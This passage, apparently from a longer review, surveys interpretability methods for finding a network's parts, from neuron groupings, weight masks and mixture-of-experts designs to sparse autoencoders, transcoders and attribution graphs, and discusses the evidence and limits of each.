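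The evidence from language models is indirect. Packed circuits need a network to suppress noise while preserving signals along real feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this in six models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They took candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and pushed the activations along one direction or a mixture of two. The models were less sensitive to mixtures than to single directions, so they were not responding only to the size of the push. In the typical fit, an even mixture had to be pushed about 5% further to have the same effect, while random directions showed almost no such difference. This is what packed circuits would need, but a model could have the same protection for other reasons.

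Real models may also hold far fewer circuits than the limit allows. The researchers behind the rotation test suggest that much of what a model memorises isn't independent. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share an answer, so one set of neurons could look up both. Bushnaq reports that early attempts to divide the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small seem rarely to find even as many rank-one pieces as a layer has neurons. Bushnaq also doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.

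## View one: the parts are the network's own units

A packed network can spread each circuit over many neurons, but nobody knows whether training packs language models that tightly. The simplest option, using the parts that the architecture already supplies, such as neurons, attention heads and single weights, is therefore still open. The best argument for these parts is that the network itself computes with them, so using them requires no approximation. The other two views rely on a second round of training to find the parts, which can add errors or patterns that the original network doesn't have. For instance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activations from a few learned directions, and the rebuilt version never quite matches the original.

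Neurons are also not an entirely arbitrary choice of parts. A ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the activations before the ReLU would change the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the neuron axes a privileged basis, because the architecture encourages features to line up with them. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs.

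### Grouping neurons that fire together

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, turned the MLP layers of ordinary T5 models into mixtures of experts without changing any of the layers' weights. Their best version works as follows:

1. Run the model on training data. For each pair of neurons, add up the product of their activations over the inputs on which both fire.
2. Treat these totals as the strengths of links in a graph, and cut the graph into groups of 32 neurons so that the strong links mostly fall inside groups.
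3. Train a small router for each layer to predict every group's total activation from the layer's input.
4. On a new input, run only the groups with the highest predictions.

If S is the set of selected groups, the layer computes

MLP_S(x) = Σ_{i in S} W₂ⁱ ReLU(W₁ⁱx + b₁ⁱ) + b₂

where W₁ⁱ and W₂ⁱ hold the weights of the neurons in group i. Selecting every group gives back the original layer exactly.

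The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance on language-understanding tasks while using 10% to 30% of their MLP parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share. T5-XLarge, which has 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% of its performance on two tasks using 10% of its neurons, whereas T5-Small, which has 60 million, needed 30% to 40%.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons form functional groups, but their own comparison with random groups weakens the case. They tested T5-Large with 20% of its neurons on sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE). For the "ideal" rows, they selected groups by their true activations, which requires running the whole layer first.

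| Groups | Selection | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Firing together | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Firing together | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

With ideal selection, random groups reduce accuracy by at most about two points more than the carefully chosen ones. Random grouping should spread the active neurons widely. If 5% of a layer's 4,096 neurons fire, each of its 128 groups contains one or two of them on average, so the best 26 groups would still miss many. Accuracy holds up anyway, which suggests that the tasks don't need all the active neurons and that the test is weak evidence about whether the groups are natural units. The grouping matters more for the trained router, probably because the activity of neurons that fire together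 is easier to predict.

The groups also differ in how often they are used. When T5-Small used 20% of its groups on the sentiment task, the router picked some for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs sent to the same rarely used group resembled one another, unlike those sent to a frequently used group. The rarely used groups therefore look more like specialists, and the frequently used ones could be part of the machinery the network needs for every input.

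The method depends on exact zeros. To apply it to BERT, which uses GELU (another smoothed ReLU), Zhang and colleagues first replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps. The new model performed almost as well as the original, but it was a slightly different network.

### Experts that overlap

*MoEfication* fixes the size of every group and puts each neuron in exactly one, but a neuron with several meanings ought to belong to several groups. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, let groups share neurons in DeiT image models, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. They cluster the tokens by their MLP activations, using an algorithm that also determines the number of clusters. They then build an expert for each cluster from the neurons whose activations vary most within it, adding neurons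 until these account for 80% of the total variance. A new token goes to the expert whose average input is closest to it in direction.

Experts can share neurons, and the method deletes any neuron that no expert uses. If it finds no clusters in a layer, it leaves the layer unchanged. The next table compares the results with the researchers' own version of MoEfication for image models. All accuracies are for ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

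| Model and method | Change in computation | Change in parameters | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, original | | | 79.7% | |
| MoEfication | −29.0% | none | 67.1% | 77.1% |
| Overlapping experts | −30.6% | −25.0% | 67.6% | 78.1% |
| DeiT-Base, original | | | 81.7% | |
| MoEfication | −34.8% | none | 57.2% | 77.6% |
| Overlapping experts | −36.3% | −32.4% | 68.5% | 80.1% |

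The last column matters most for saving computation, but the column before it matters more for understanding the original network, because 30 epochs of retraining can teach the experts to do things that the original neurons didn't do. Before retraining, extraction from DeiT-Base lost 13 points of accuracy. Part of the loss may come from selecting neurons by their variance. A neuron that fires strongly and steadily throughout a cluster has low variance, so the method tends to leave it out, even though removing it changes the output.

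The experts in later layers seem more specialised. In layer 6, tokens from each kind of image spread fairly evenly over the experts, while in layer 11 they concentrate on a few.

### Masks over single weights

Two computations can use the same neuron but different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare neurons to wires and argue that one should look for modules among the weights instead. They freeze a trained network, choose a subtask, and learn which weights the subtask needs. Each weight wᵢ gets a mask value Mᵢ of 0 or 1, drawn with a probability that depends on a learned number lᵢ. Training minimises

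loss on the subtask with weights Mᵢwᵢ + α Σᵢ lᵢ

where α sets how strongly the method favours removing weights. The mask can only keep or delete a weight. If it could also rescale weights, it might change what the network computes.

In one experiment, a network learned to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. With the mask for the first pair applied, accuracy was 100% on that pair and 1% on the second, the same as guessing. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask to delete only the weights the first pair needed. A plain feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on the first pair but stayed at 94% on the second. The network had apparently learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights.

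In another experiment, a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication. The two tasks shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. The amount of sharing seemed to depend more on whether tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they performed the same operation. So we shouldn't expect a network to contain a single part for each kind of computation. In image classifiers, some weights mattered for only one class of picture.

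Masks directly test whether a set of weights is sufficient for a task, and inverted masks test whether those weights are necessary. But someone has to choose the task first, so the method can't list the parts of an unfamiliar network. Mask training also searches so many subsets of weights that it may find one that solves the task in a way the full network doesn't. The inverted mask partly guards against this, because deleting weights that the network never used for the task shouldn't hurt its performance on that task.

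### Circuits made of neurons

The best recent evidence for neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce. They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They measured the model's preference as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If m is this difference, the faithfulness of a set of neurons C is

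(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, m(C) is the result when every neuron outside C stays at its average activation, and m(∅) is the result when all of them do. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the fully averaged one by 0, and the circuit by 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging the neurons in C and leaving the others alone. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

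About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. This was about as few as the SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than SAEs, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices:

- Earlier work measured the output of the MLP layer, after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
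- Earlier work ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which averages the effect of small changes over several steps and is noisy in deep models. The newer method, RelP, treats the model as linear around the current input. It holds the attention patterns and the gating part of each SiLU fixed, then multiplies each neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the answer.

RelP only ranks the neurons. The final test runs the original model, so errors in RelP's linear approximation can produce a bad ranking but can't make a bad circuit look good.

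The test is still easier than explaining the model's full behaviour, because it covers one contrast between two verb forms, in sentences built from four templates. The other neurons keep contributing their average values, and the attention layers run as usual. Kervadec and colleagues, who compared whole probability distributions, needed far more of the network. The connections between neurons are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

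They also traced a question that takes two steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

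The steering results are good evidence that individual neurons can have understandable effects, although altering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The descriptions also suggest that some neurons have several meanings. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Neither description would tell a reader what the neuron does in this circuit, even though the researchers chose these 23 neurons because their descriptions were unusually helpful.

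Attention heads raise a related problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that attempts to trace attention patterns in large models usually don't produce simple circuits, because of superposition across heads. If several heads together perform one computation and each also takes part in others, a list of important heads won't separate the computations.

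### Does a mixture of experts reduce superposition?

If units in ordinary networks have too many meanings, one response is to train networks whose units have fewer. Mixture-of-experts models are an obvious candidate, since features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by extending the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert compresses a list of features and tries to recover it, and the output is

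x′ = Σₑ wₑ ReLU(WₑᵀWₑx + bₑ)

where e runs over the selected experts and wₑ is the router's share for expert e. The researchers gave a dense model 20 dimensions for 100 features, then divided the same number of dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model stored more features per dimension and always had the lowest error, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

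This partly supports the idea that routing can replace some superposition. With ordinary initialization, 461 of 1,000 experts in a larger test represented no feature cleanly. The paper also counts a feature as "monosemantic" if it doesn't interfere with other features, but neurons can be polysemantic even without that interference. The data were synthetic and the model had no attention, so we can't infer much about how superposition works in a large language model.

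### Monet's quarter of a million experts

A few large experts will probably each cover many topics. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, therefore trained language models with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the design assembles experts from halves. It keeps 512 first layers and 512 second layers, and every pairing is an expert:

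E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b¹_i) + b²_j

Here σ is the activation function, U_i and b¹_i belong to first layer i, and V_j and b²_j belong to second layer j. The router scores the two halves separately and multiplies the scores to get the share of expert (i, j). A second version of Monet splits each expert into left and right halves instead, and it generally performed better.

The models lost little ability. With 4.1 billion parameters, the better version averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a dense 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. Many experts also had recognisable subjects. One responded to US states, and two others distinguished the "Bay" in "Bay Area" from the "Bay" in "Bayesian".

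Park and colleagues then removed experts by topic. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts for one programming language lowered the score in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the language, while the average for the others fell by less than 2. In a general model, they removed the 4.1% of experts whose use was most correlated with toxic text. The probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt fell from 93% to 77%, and the benchmark average did not change. Removing 14.4% of the experts lowered the probability to 56% but also lowered the benchmark average by about a point.

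These controls are useful, but they act on large groups of experts and provide little evidence about whether a single expert does one thing. There are also fewer than 262,144 separate parts, because each first layer appears in 512 experts. Changing one expert's weights therefore changes those of many others, so removing a single pairing requires intervening on the routing.

### Turning a mixture into one wide layer

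Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, ask what makes neurons readable in the first place. In small chess models, they found that wider MLP layers helped, and that making the activations sparser usually did too. A mixture of experts can provide both. If zⱼ is the list of activations in expert j and ωⱼ is its share from the router, the layer's output is

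y = Σⱼ Wⱼ(ωⱼzⱼ) = Wz

where Wⱼ is the expert's output matrix, W places all these matrices side by side, and z joins all the scaled activations into one long list. The mixture is thus a single wide MLP, in which the neurons of unselected experts are exactly zero.

To make z sparser, their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in each expert and a router that favors experts in which few neurons are likely to fire. The router estimates this with little compute by treating an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions. This gives a mean μ and spread σ for the neurons' inputs, so about Φ(μ/σ) of them should be positive, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ/σ is −1, for example, about 16% of the neurons should fire.

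Chess gives a clear standard for testing whether neurons are readable, because the state of the board is known. Yang and colleagues trained models on written records of games and scored their neurons in two ways. Coverage is how well the best neuron for each property of the board detects that property, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction is how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

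| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, first and second layers | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER, single-neuron experts | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

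Monet did worse than the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that multiplying two scores makes the experts depend on each other too much. Having more experts, or experts that look more specialised, evidently doesn't guarantee neurons that track the facts of the task.

The results for MoE-X are encouraging, but they don't show that sparsity caused them. Most of its advantage over the ordinary MoE in reconstruction comes from ReLU, yet switching the dense model to ReLU made both scores slightly worse. The models also have the same number of active parameters but different totals. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, and a score based on the best neuron for each property tends to favour the model with more neurons.

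On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 and 31.6 for the same GPT-2 running on SAE reconstructions. The researchers also asked a language model to describe each neuron and to predict from the description whether a passage would activate it. The small MoE-X roughly matched the SAE features on this test, and a larger version beat them. MoE-X's neurons can therefore both run the model and be described, while SAE features can do both only with some loss in performance.

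### Experts of a single neuron

The smallest possible expert is one neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes a step further and removes the neuron's activation function. In one channel of the layer,

y = Σ_{i selected} gᵢ wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z)

where z is the layer's input, and the router selects eight neurons and gives each a weight gᵢ. The full layer adds up several such channels. Each neuron is a rank-one matrix, and once the gates are known, the whole layer is just a sum of those matrices. This is very close to the S(x) of the factored view, except that the designer built in the parts and the rule for choosing them.

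Removing the nonlinearity improved the model. At 1.2 billion parameters, its perplexity was 18.2 without the nonlinearity and between 20.6 and 21.1 when Schug restored it with any of three common activation functions. The choice of neurons already depends nonlinearly on the input, which seems to provide enough nonlinearity. For the same training computation, the design was competitive with dense layers and other MoE layers. That comparison counts arithmetic operations, and current hardware performs such sparse operations less efficiently.

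Schug tested how readable the layers are in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar roles, such as names or forms of "to be", tended to select similar sets of neurons. To check whether these sets carry facts, Schug used prompts such as "The turtle was", where the stories would usually continue with "slow". The test ran the model on one noun while forcing the gates that a different noun would produce. If m is the model's preference for the first noun's adjective over the second's, the effect is

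(m with swapped gates − m on the first noun) / (m on the second noun − m on the first noun)

If the preference is 2 for the first noun, −2 for the second and 1 after the swap, the effect is 0.25. The measured effects were moderate, even with the gates swapped in every layer. Some of the information probably travels through attention and the token embeddings.

The study looks at sets of neurons, so it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. The design also moves the difficult part of the computation into the router. We can read exactly what the selected neurons do to the input, but we would also have to understand the router to explain why the model selected those eight.

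### Networks with very few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrain the weights themselves. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. They also allow only about one in four activations to be non-zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many computations, and a concept spread over many neurons would need more connections than the model has.

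They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over neurons and channels (single coordinates that a layer reads or writes), fixed the masked ones at their average values, and looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

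The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A single later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The full model did make this mistake. This correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs supports the explanation much more than a plausible description of familiar inputs would.

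The researchers chose these examples partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day to work out. In a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they could only partly interpret the nodes. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained, far more than in dense models.

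The main drawback is the computation sparse models need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable models.

### From a readable model to an existing one

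Understanding a readable model also isn't enough to explain how a different, dense model works, even if the two give similar answers. Long lists caused dense models of similar ability to make the same bracket mistake, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model share mechanisms. But a dense model could make that mistake for another reason.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a learned "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also includes mixed runs that start in one model and finish in the other, with their predictions trained to match those of the dense model alone.

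They then changed one channel in the sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one, and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Bridges address the right problem, but they give up the main advantage of using the network's own units. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its learned features. Anyone who uses a bridge to explain a dense model has to trust both the bridge's translation and the sparse model. So far the evidence comes from two hand-picked channels in four-layer models. It shows that a bridge can carry a feature from one model to the other, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit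 as the sparse one.

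## View two: the parts are directions in the activations

Methods based on the second view learn the parts from the dense model's own activations, without training a sparse model alongside it. They assume that each concept the model represents has its own direction in activation space, and that only a few of these directions are in use at a time. If a layer's activation vector points partly along "Texas" and partly along "capital city", someone who knew both directions could tell how strongly each concept is present.

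### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

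Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Suppose x contains 3 units of a single direction of length one. The loss is then (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the latent comes out at 2.5. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK form:

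z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents at k, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. JumpReLU, another common choice, zeroes any value below a threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged.

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. In large SAEs, many latents tend to die, meaning they never fire. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some tests, but only 7% did in the 16-million-latent SAE. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the layer to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. By that measure, the same SAE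 scores 98.2%.

An SAE divides up a layer's activations, not the computation the network performs on them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure how a latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it, but only for one input at a time. A latent for Polish surnames may activate a later latent on one prompt but not on another.

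### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained a wide, sparse layer to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Apart from a constant vector, this transcoder computes

TC(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ) dᵢ

where eᵢ is the direction latent i reads and dᵢ is the direction it writes. The training loss is the same as for an SAE, except that the target is MLP(x) instead of x.

This is a mixture of experts. In the formula for an MoE layer, y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), the gate gᵢ(x) is ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the expert's output Eᵢ(x) is the constant vector dᵢ. The input determines how much of dᵢ the expert adds, but it can't change the direction. Unlike in an ordinary MoE layer, the gates don't have to add up to one. Because each expert is so simple, a transcoder needs a great many of them.

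Fixed directions make the connections between layers easy to calculate. If latent i has the value zᵢ, its direct contribution to the input of latent j in a later layer is

zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5 and zᵢ is 4, the contribution is 2. The same calculation works with the model's token embeddings. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, Dunefsky and colleagues could tell that the latent responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones, without running the model on any text.

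They also checked whether transcoder latents are as easy to interpret as SAE latents. They shuffled 50 of each from Pythia-410M and looked at the passages that activated each latent most, without knowing which method it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to favor either method in a sample this size.

### Cross-layer transcoders

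Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aᵐ is the list of latents at layer m, the prediction for the MLP at layer l is

ŷˡ = Σ_{m ≤ l} W^{m→l} aᵐ

so each latent has a separate write direction for every layer it can reach. Training minimises the squared errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

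The main benefit of a CLT is shorter explanations. Models often seem to amplify the same signal over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a chain of nearly identical latents to describe this, while a CLT can use a single latent. For one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

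Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. Their largest CLTs for the two models compare as follows.

| Model | Latents | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

A "replacement model" substitutes a CLT's predictions for the output of every MLP layer and leaves the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Still, modest errors in each layer evidently add up and often change the most likely token.

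### Attribution graphs

Since the replacement model is often wrong, the researchers explain a particular output by building a local replacement model for that one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds each layer's reconstruction error back in, so the MLP outputs stay as they were. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model gives exactly the original output, but only because the added errors correct whatever the latents get wrong, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

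Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph:

1. Make a node for each active latent at each token position, each token of the prompt, each error term, and each likely next token.
2. Draw an edge from every earlier node to every later latent or output it can affect. The edge's weight is the value of the source multiplied by the total strength of the linear routes to the target, including routes through attention heads.
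3. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
4. Group latents with similar roles by hand, and label the groups.

When everything nonlinear is held fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold, so before pruning, the graph describes the local replacement model exactly. The researchers test whether it also describes the original model by changing latents there and checking that the effects match.

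One of their graphs shows how Haiku computes 36 + 59. Some latents track the approximate size of the sum, while others track its last digit. One group of last-digit latents responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes numbers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of 95 and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph seems right about the two pathways but less reliable about the details.

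More systematic checks gave similar results. The influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers.

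### Experts that are linear maps

A latent for "6 + 9" is accurate but wasteful if the model really adds numbers with a general geometric operation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argue that transcoders "shatter" computation into pieces like this, and that covering a whole model would probably take an astronomical number of them. Their alternative (MOLT) gives each expert a matrix:

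f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The gate φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) works much as it does in a transcoder. But the expert applies the low-rank matrix UₜVₜ to the input, so its output can vary in both magnitude and direction. On Haiku, a mixture of ranks gave the best results. For each transform of rank 512, there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, which gives each rank about the same share of the parameters.

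In one layer of Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error for the same number of active parts than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. But counting active parts favors MOLTs, because one active transform of rank 512 contains as many rank-one pieces as 512 active transcoder latents. The lower error could therefore come partly from larger parts, not only from better ones.

A second test compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a tiny change in each input coordinate. Each active transcoder latent contributes the rank-one matrix dᵢeᵢᵀ, so a transcoder with 88 active latents has a Jacobian of rank 88 at most. MOLTs don't have this limit. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were considerably closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were, and larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller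 ones.

The drawback is that a transform has no fixed write direction, so the simple dot product between latents no longer works. Lindsey and colleagues use SAEs before and after the layer to see which latents a transform connects. Some results were readable, but others were rather unhelpful, such as a "France" transform that carries a signal from a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent. They describe the work as preliminary.

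Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, go further and give every expert a full-rank matrix. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) computes

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀz

where z is an ordinary dense hidden layer, and the gates aₙ are zero for all but K experts. For GPT-2 they use 21,490 experts. Storing a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion numbers, so they set

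Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

All experts share the matrix D, and expert n multiplies each output coordinate by the corresponding factor in the list cₙ. This reduces the total to about 19 million numbers. If none of these factors is zero, the multiplication doesn't change the rank, so every expert has the same rank as D.

Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders that had the same number of parameters, on GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the original MLP with an MxD gave a lower next-token loss than replacing it with a transcoder at every level of sparsity tested, and the MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. MxDs also outperformed skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output and had slightly more parameters.

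The experts seemed about as specialised as transcoder latents. Individual experts were competitive at detecting topics such as categories of news. The researchers also strengthened single experts while the model generated text, and two language models scored the text for fluency and for a common theme. The trade-off between the two scores was similar to that for transcoders.

MxDs clearly approximate a layer better, but whether they divide it into better parts is less clear. Adding up the active experts gives D diag(Σₙ aₙcₙ), which is the shared matrix D with its outputs rescaled. The whole hidden layer z is computed on every input, and the full rank comes from D, which all the experts share. So some of the accuracy probably comes from keeping a dense layer in the middle. Although few experts are active, understanding what one of them does also requires understanding z and D. Lindsey and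 colleagues suspect that their low-rank transforms learn narrower and more readable roles, though they say the two designs need more comparison.

### The case for learned directions

The best argument for this view is that its methods already run on large models. The 16 million latents for GPT-4 and the 30 million for Haiku were trained on commercial systems, which are far larger than the readable weight-sparse transformers of the previous section. Other groups have since rebuilt the attribution-graph method for open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Anthropic is also still developing SAEs, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

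The latents are also often interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to estimate how well people could understand each kind of part. CLT latents scored higher than per-layer transcoder latents, and both scored much higher than neurons with their weaker activations removed.

Most importantly, interventions have supported circuits that the graphs suggested. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words to its first letter, and the paths meet in latents that promote "DAG". Suppressing the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for "say DA_", as the graph predicted. Nobody had to specify those steps in advance, which is an advantage over learning a mask for a task chosen beforehand.

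The interventions were fairly coarse, however. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once, often by reversing their sign, and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such interventions can confirm the outline of a circuit, but they don't test most of the edges in the graph.

### A different kind of function

A transcoder is a different function from the layer it imitates. A gated neuron in a current model multiplies two readings of the input together, while a transcoder latent applies a threshold to one reading. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training text wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism, since the two functions could still differ on other inputs. A transcoder might memorise cases that the model handles with a general rule. The post *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* also reports cases where feature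 splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one, left no latent for the direction the model was using.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may also skip steps that the model uses, because its latents can write to several layers. In one example, per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT replaced this chain with early Copenhagen latents that write directly to later layers. If the model does use the chain, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model computes its answer.

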